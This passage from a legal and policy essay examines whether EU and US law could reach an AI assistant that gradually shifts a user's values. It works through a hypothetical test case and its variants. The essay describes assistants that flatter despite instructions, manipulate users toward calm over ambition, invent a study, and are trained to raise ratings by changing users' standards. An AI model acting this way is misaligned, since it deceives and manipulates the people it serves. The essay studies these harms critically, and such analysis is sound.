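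**Records of the training objectives** would show what the company rewarded. In COMMERCIAL, they would show that it had tuned the replies to raise renewals and time spent, and in the base version, only that it had rewarded high ratings. Written instructions to the model are less reliable evidence. Nepal and colleagues found that the career agent praised people in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, although it had been instructed not to flatter and to challenge people gently. The company therefore could not disprove a leaning by producing an instruction to be balanced.

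The company's internal tests could supply the hardest part of the proof, which is the effect on users' decisions. Companies often give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. To detect a difference between 10 and 12 per cent in how many people drop an ambition, the company would need about 3,800 users per group, which is easy with a million users. It probably has not measured this, because subscription renewals are easier to count than abandoned degrees, but it could look for users who later mention having withdrawn from a course.

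In COMMERCIAL, an authority could argue causation persuasively if the versions differed clearly, the records showed the renewal target, and more users gave up their plans with the tuned version in an internal test. In the base version, the authority could probably prove the leaning within weeks. But the published experiments are too short and too far removed from decisions about how to live to show that the leaning was likely to make users abandon a degree, so the authority would need evidence that only the company could provide.

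## Whether the law should protect people's values from AI influence

Every law examined so far covers a change in someone's values only when it is tied to something else, such as a decision, a purchase, a damaged friendship or an undisclosed purpose. Some researchers see this as a gap that lawmakers should close. Others think a law to close it would do more harm than the influence it was meant to prevent.

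### Proposals to regulate changes in preference

Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong raised the problem in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, they argued that harm should include lost time and the loss of an unmanipulated opinion, as well as physical and psychological damage. If an authority could rely on either of those losses, it would not have to show that the user in the test case was poorer or unhappier, which is the hardest thing to show in the base version.

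Their other paper that year, *Recognising the Importance of Preference Change*, called for a field of research on how AI systems change what people want. It distinguished permissible changes from manipulation and pointed out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may want to learn to like exercise, for example, but not want a game to make her crave its daily rewards.

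In 2023 Franklin and colleagues proposed banning AI systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" people's preferences. They defined a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a liking or disliking. This definition covers the user's new liking for calm, but also a taste for jazz that someone picks up from a music service. They also kept the word "purposefully". The base version probably doesn't meet their test of purpose, so even their proposed ban might not have covered it.

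Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) start from consumer law. In a May policy brief for the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, they argue that existing rules examine single decisions, while companies that profit from engagement can steer people's "behaviour and goals over time". Their proposals include:

- widening "commercial practices" to cover every influence, design and interaction that consumers encounter online;
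- banning design that structurally subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy;
- making traders show that their designs do not exploit users, instead of making consumers prove that they do.

The wider definition would settle whether advice about a thesis is a commercial practice, but an authority relying on the Directive's general test would still have to show a likely effect on a decision about a product. The ban on exploitative design fits COMMERCIAL, where the company's interest in renewals shapes the advice, but not the base version, where the company gains nothing from the withdrawal.

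Reversing the burden of proof might help the user most, since the company holds the training records and the results of its internal tests. A company could fairly object that it cannot prove it never exploited anyone in millions of private conversations. But under the approach in a report that Albert and colleagues quote, the trader would have to explain itself only once there was some indication of an unfair practice. Tests showing that the AI's replies lean toward certain values could count as one.

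### Freedom of thought

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 10 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may limit how people manifest their beliefs, but under the usual interpretation they may never interfere with the beliefs themselves, even in the public interest.

In *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017), the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre divided the right to freedom of thought into three parts: keeping one's thoughts private, not having them manipulated, and not being punished for them. The second part seems to fit the test case well. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz also wants stronger legal protection for the mind, but a distinction he and Reinhard Merkel drew in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014) would help the company. They separated influences that reach the mind through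 the senses, such as arguments, from interventions that act on the brain directly, such as drugs, and considered direct interventions much harder to justify. An assistant's replies would fall in the first group, because they reach the user as words she reads.

Because the right to freedom of thought is absolute, courts have a reason to interpret "manipulation" narrowly. If one-sided advice interfered with the right, it could never be justified, and sermons, advertising and election campaigns could be unlawful for the same reason.

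The European Court of Human Rights has come closest to the issue in cases about religious conversion, which can thoroughly change a person's values. *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993) concerned a Jehovah's Witness whom Greece had convicted after he called at a woman's home to discuss religion. The Court found that the conviction violated his rights, but accepted that states may act against improper methods, such as pressure on people in distress. In *Larissis v Greece* (1998), it let Greece punish air force officers for trying to convert airmen under their command, but not for trying to convert civilians.

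These judgments concern what a state may forbid, not what it must forbid. They depend on pressure and power, not on how deeply the person changed. Nobody pressured the user in the base version. The adult with depression is closer to someone in distress, and any adviser gains some power over a person who confides in them for eight months. However, the user can close the app, while an airman could not leave his unit.

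A user could not easily rely on freedom of thought against a company, because the Convention binds states, and the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. States can have a duty to protect people from private companies. In *Eweida v United Kingdom* (2013), for example, the Court held that the UK had failed to protect an employee whom British Airways had stopped from wearing a visible cross. The Court of Justice has also applied a few Charter rights directly between private parties, including the ban on religious discrimination in *Egenberger* (2018), but it has not clearly done so for freedom of thought. The right is therefore more useful as an argument for new legislation than as a claim in court.

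### Influence that people accept from one another

Teachers, therapists, clergy and novelists change what people value, often deliberately, and many people are grateful to them. Anyone who wants to ban AI assistants from doing the same has to explain how their influence is different.

Openness is part of the difference. A churchgoer knows that a priest speaks for a religion, and a reader can turn from one novelist to another, but the user in the base version thought she was getting advice about her own situation. Scale may also matter, since a biased therapist sees a few dozen clients while an assistant can bring the same bias to conversations with a million people. But a bestselling novel also has a million readers, and few people want to regulate its outlook. The difference in openness is more convincing, and it supports a duty of disclosure better than a ban.

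The law restricts some human influence on values. In *Kjeldsen v Denmark* (1976), a case about compulsory sex education, the European Court of Human Rights held that the state must convey knowledge in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and may not indoctrinate pupils. A court can apply that standard without deciding which values are right. But the standard limits the power of states over children who have to attend school, and applying it to a product that adults choose and pay for would extend it considerably.

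State neutrality is a more serious difficulty. To find that the assistant damaged the user's values, an official would seem to need an approved view of how to live, like the "core socialist values" in China's draft. A supporter of regulation could try to avoid this by asking which changes the user would have accepted beforehand, an idea that builds on the 2022 work on preferences about preference change. In the first month she wanted help finishing her degree, so she would probably have objected to an assistant that gradually talked her out of it.

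This test does not rank ambition above calm, but it has other problems. Most people have no settled view on how their values should be allowed to change, and some would have refused a change they were later glad of. A rule that favors examined values over values people have drifted into is also not perfectly neutral, though far more people would accept it than an official view on degrees.

An assistant also cannot avoid all influence. When someone asks whether to finish a degree, even a list of arguments has an order, and a refusal to answer may suggest that the question is unimportant. Rahman and colleagues found that people's value priorities shifted temporarily even when the models had instructions not to recommend anything. An assistant therefore could not obey a rule that banned all influence.

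A company can still measure a leaning that persists across thousands of conversations and reduce it, but it is hard to decide how far. An even split between soothing and encouraging replies isn't necessarily neutral, because most people in the user's position might be better off finishing, or most might be better off stopping. A regulator would have to judge what is better for most of them before it could call a leaning excessive, but it could require the company to disclose a leaning without making that judgment.

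### US courts on chatbot output

In the United States, the First Amendment severely limits the government's power to restrict speech because of the ideas it expresses. Whether the amendment protects an AI assistant's replies depends first on whether they count as speech.

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of intimate exchanges with one of its companion chatbots. The company moved to dismiss the case, arguing partly that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. According to Courthouse News, she faulted the company for not explaining how its chatbot resembled other protected media.

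She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". No appeals court reviewed either point, because Character.AI agreed to settle the case and related suits, as Tech Justice Law Project's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) reports.

Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the judge's doubt that the chatbot's output is speech plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. He also rejects the distinction between defects and ideas, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He contrasts the ruling with *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. That court reasoned that First Amendment protection should be strongest when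 expression strongly affects people. If so, the case for protecting a conversation would be stronger the more deeply it changed someone's values.

Also in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, after ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. The court applied ordinary defamation law, including a fault standard that exists to protect speech. Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* that this approach treats the output much like a publisher's speech, although the court never decided whether it was.

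A later ruling on social media went the other way. California's SB 976 bars social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without their parents' consent. In August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the judge regarded a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as speech. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the state, welcomed the decision. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the ruling protects a company's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend speech.

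The mirror comparison does not fit the test case. An assistant writes its own replies, while a feed arranges what other people have posted. And the leaning in the base version reflected the tastes of the people who rated replies, not the interests of a user who had asked for a study plan.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the question. The issue is before a federal court again in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

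#### Speakers and listeners

Opponents of free-speech protection for chatbots focus on the speaker. The TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in *Garcia* that a language model's output is not speech because it has no human intent or expressive purpose behind it. The law professor Eugene Volokh would give chatbots largely the same protection as controversial songs and violent video games (Media Law Resource Center's *AI and Online Child Safety Dominate Agenda at San Francisco Digital Conference*).

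Dobson Santiago thinks courts should consider the listener's rights instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. The foreign governments that sent it had doubtful rights under the US Constitution, but the people who wanted to read it had a right to receive it. By the same reasoning, a user could have a right to read an assistant's replies even if no person wrote them.

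This is the best argument for protecting chatbot speech, because it does not depend on what happens inside a model. It also addresses a warning, reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that without protection a government could forbid chatbots to recognise more than two genders. A power to correct an assistant's leanings on degrees and friendship would be hard to separate from a power to correct its leanings on religion or politics. Courts will probably protect most conversational advice to adults.

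#### What a legislature could still do

AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity among the kinds of speech the law may still punish. No version of the test case contains any of them. A court would almost certainly strike down a law that forbade assistants to favour acceptance over striving, because it would single out one viewpoint. A law against causing any lasting change in a user's values would not single out a viewpoint, but it would punish speech for being persuasive.

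A legislature would struggle to require AI companies to present both sides. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld such a duty for broadcasters and called the rights of viewers and listeners "paramount". But it relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and it later declined to extend that reasoning to newspapers or the internet. A company could still choose to offer the balanced replies in OPEN.

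Dobson Santiago would let the state regulate how a system is built but not the ideas it expresses, and admits that in a chatbot the two are often the same. If a company builds a system to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is the language itself. The distinction still matters when choosing a rule, because a legislature has a better chance of defending a ban on training chatbots to increase subscription renewals than a ban on soothing replies, although both would affect many of the same conversations.

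European lawmakers have more freedom. Article 10 of the Convention also protects the right to receive ideas, but it permits restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as protecting health or the rights of others. A general ban on changing people's values would still be hard to defend as proportionate if a milder rule could deal with most of the problem.

### Four narrower rules

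Lawmakers could regulate how companies build, test and describe assistants without forbidding the assistants to change anyone's values. The table shows how four such rules would probably work in the test case.

| Rule | Base | OPEN | FALSE CLAIM | COMMERCIAL | VULNERABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of leanings | Applies if the company must also test for them | The company complies | Reaches the leaning but not the invented study | Applies, and extends to the renewal target | Applies, but a notice may help these users less |
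| Duty of loyalty | Applies only if loyalty includes respect for the user's stated goals | The company probably complies | As in the base version, since inventing a study is careless more than disloyal | Applies | As in the base version |
| Ban on training that rewards making users easier to satisfy | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| Audits for drift in users' values | Would find the change if many users shared it | Might find a change that few people would object to | Would find the effect but not the false claim | Would find the change if many users shared it | Would find the change only if auditors studied these users separately |

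#### Disclosure of leanings

In the base version, nobody at the company had noticed the assistant's leaning, so a disclosure rule would help the user only if it came with a duty to test. The company would have to run common questions about work, study and relationships through the assistant and tell users, in the conversation, about any consistent leaning in the answers.

The rule would miss leanings on questions that nobody thought to test, and it would do little for users who read the notice and forget it. It would also require warnings about some good advice. If an assistant consistently discourages people from gambling away their savings, for example, a warning about that leaning would only make the advice look suspect. Lawmakers could limit the duty to questions on which reasonable people disagree, but companies would then argue about which questions those are.

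In the United States, the wording of the notice would affect whether the government could require it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985) lets the government require advertisers to disclose factual and uncontroversial information. A statement that an assistant gave soothing replies in 88 of 100 tests is factual. A court would be unlikely to let the government require a statement that the assistant undervalues ambition, because that is an opinion. The Court also blocked California's required notices for pregnancy centres in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), so even a factual notice might fail if its subject were controversial enough.

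#### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers must put the people they serve ahead of their own interests. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies entrusted with people's personal information should have similar duties, and that the Constitution gives the state more room to regulate speech within relationships of trust. A user who confides in an assistant for eight months is plausibly in such a relationship. *NIFLA* weakens the constitutional argument, because the Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection.

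The duty fits COMMERCIAL best. A doctor who chose treatments because they brought patients back would be disloyal even if the patients felt better. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company which profits from its users' attention would owe conflicting loyalties to users and shareholders. This is a good reason to doubt that companies would obey a vague duty, but a weaker objection to a specific one, such as a ban on tuning personal advice to raise renewals.

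In the base version the company has no competing interest, so an authority would have to say what loyalty to the user requires. The rule for lawyers, that the client sets the goals, is a useful answer. A lawyer may openly tell a client that a lawsuit is a mistake, but may not quietly work against it while appearing to help. Under the same rule, an assistant could openly advise the user to give up her degree, but if she asked for a study plan, it could not respond by gently discouraging her for months.

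This duty would cover the base version without requiring an official view of the good life, but only until she changed her goal. By the fourth month, the assistant would arguably be respecting her new goal. A strict version of the duty would also discourage frank advice, because a company worried about liability might train its assistant to support whatever users said they wanted, including plans that a good friend would question.

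#### A ban on rewarding easier satisfaction

A system rewarded for satisfying users can increase its reward by improving its replies or by changing the users. Franklin and colleagues mention a similar incentive in recommender systems, which may benefit from making people's behaviour more predictable. The strength of the incentive depends on the period over which training adds up the reward.

Suppose a user who judges her weeks by what she got done rates a system's replies 6 out of 10 on average, but would rate them 8 if she judged her weeks by how calm she felt. If training scores each reply separately, the system gets no credit for a reply that raises her later ratings. If training adds up her ratings from all 85 conversations, changing her standard after the first 20 adds 2 points to each of the remaining 65, or 130 points in total. The system could give some replies she rates lower early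 on and still end up with a much higher total.

A ban on the second kind of training would probably cover COMMERCIAL, because renewals come months into a subscription. An authority could check compliance from the training records without reading anyone's conversations or judging anyone's values. But the ban would not cover the base version, where soothing replies earn better ratings immediately and the change in the user is a by-product.

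Such a law could also stop companies from fixing the problem. A developer worried about instant ratings might ask users a year later whether the advice had served them well, and train the assistant on their answers. That would reward good advice, but it would also reward making people content with whatever had happened, much as adaptive preferences do. A legislature could not easily forbid training that makes people content and still allow training that improves advice, because the method is the same.

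#### Audits for drift in users' values

An audit could randomly assign volunteers to the ordinary assistant or to a more balanced version, and ask both groups the same questions about their priorities every few months. This is the only one of the four rules that tests directly for value change, and it could reveal a shift nobody at the company had suspected. The comparison group is essential because people's values also change with age, illness and new jobs, and a company should not be held responsible for those changes.

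Opposite changes could cancel out in the average. A shift also doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a user in OPEN who heard both sides and changed her mind would count towards it as much as a user who changed hers in the base version.

The audit also raises privacy problems. The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal philosophical beliefs, and a company that knew what each user cared about would be better equipped to influence them. Compulsory questions about values would also conflict with freedom of thought, which Alegre describes as including keeping one's thoughts private. Using panels of a few thousand volunteers, run by an outside body, would avoid most of these problems. Fining companies for drift would punish persuasion that nobody objects to. It would be better if a company whose assistant moved people's values more than the balanced version did had to find out why and tell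 its users.
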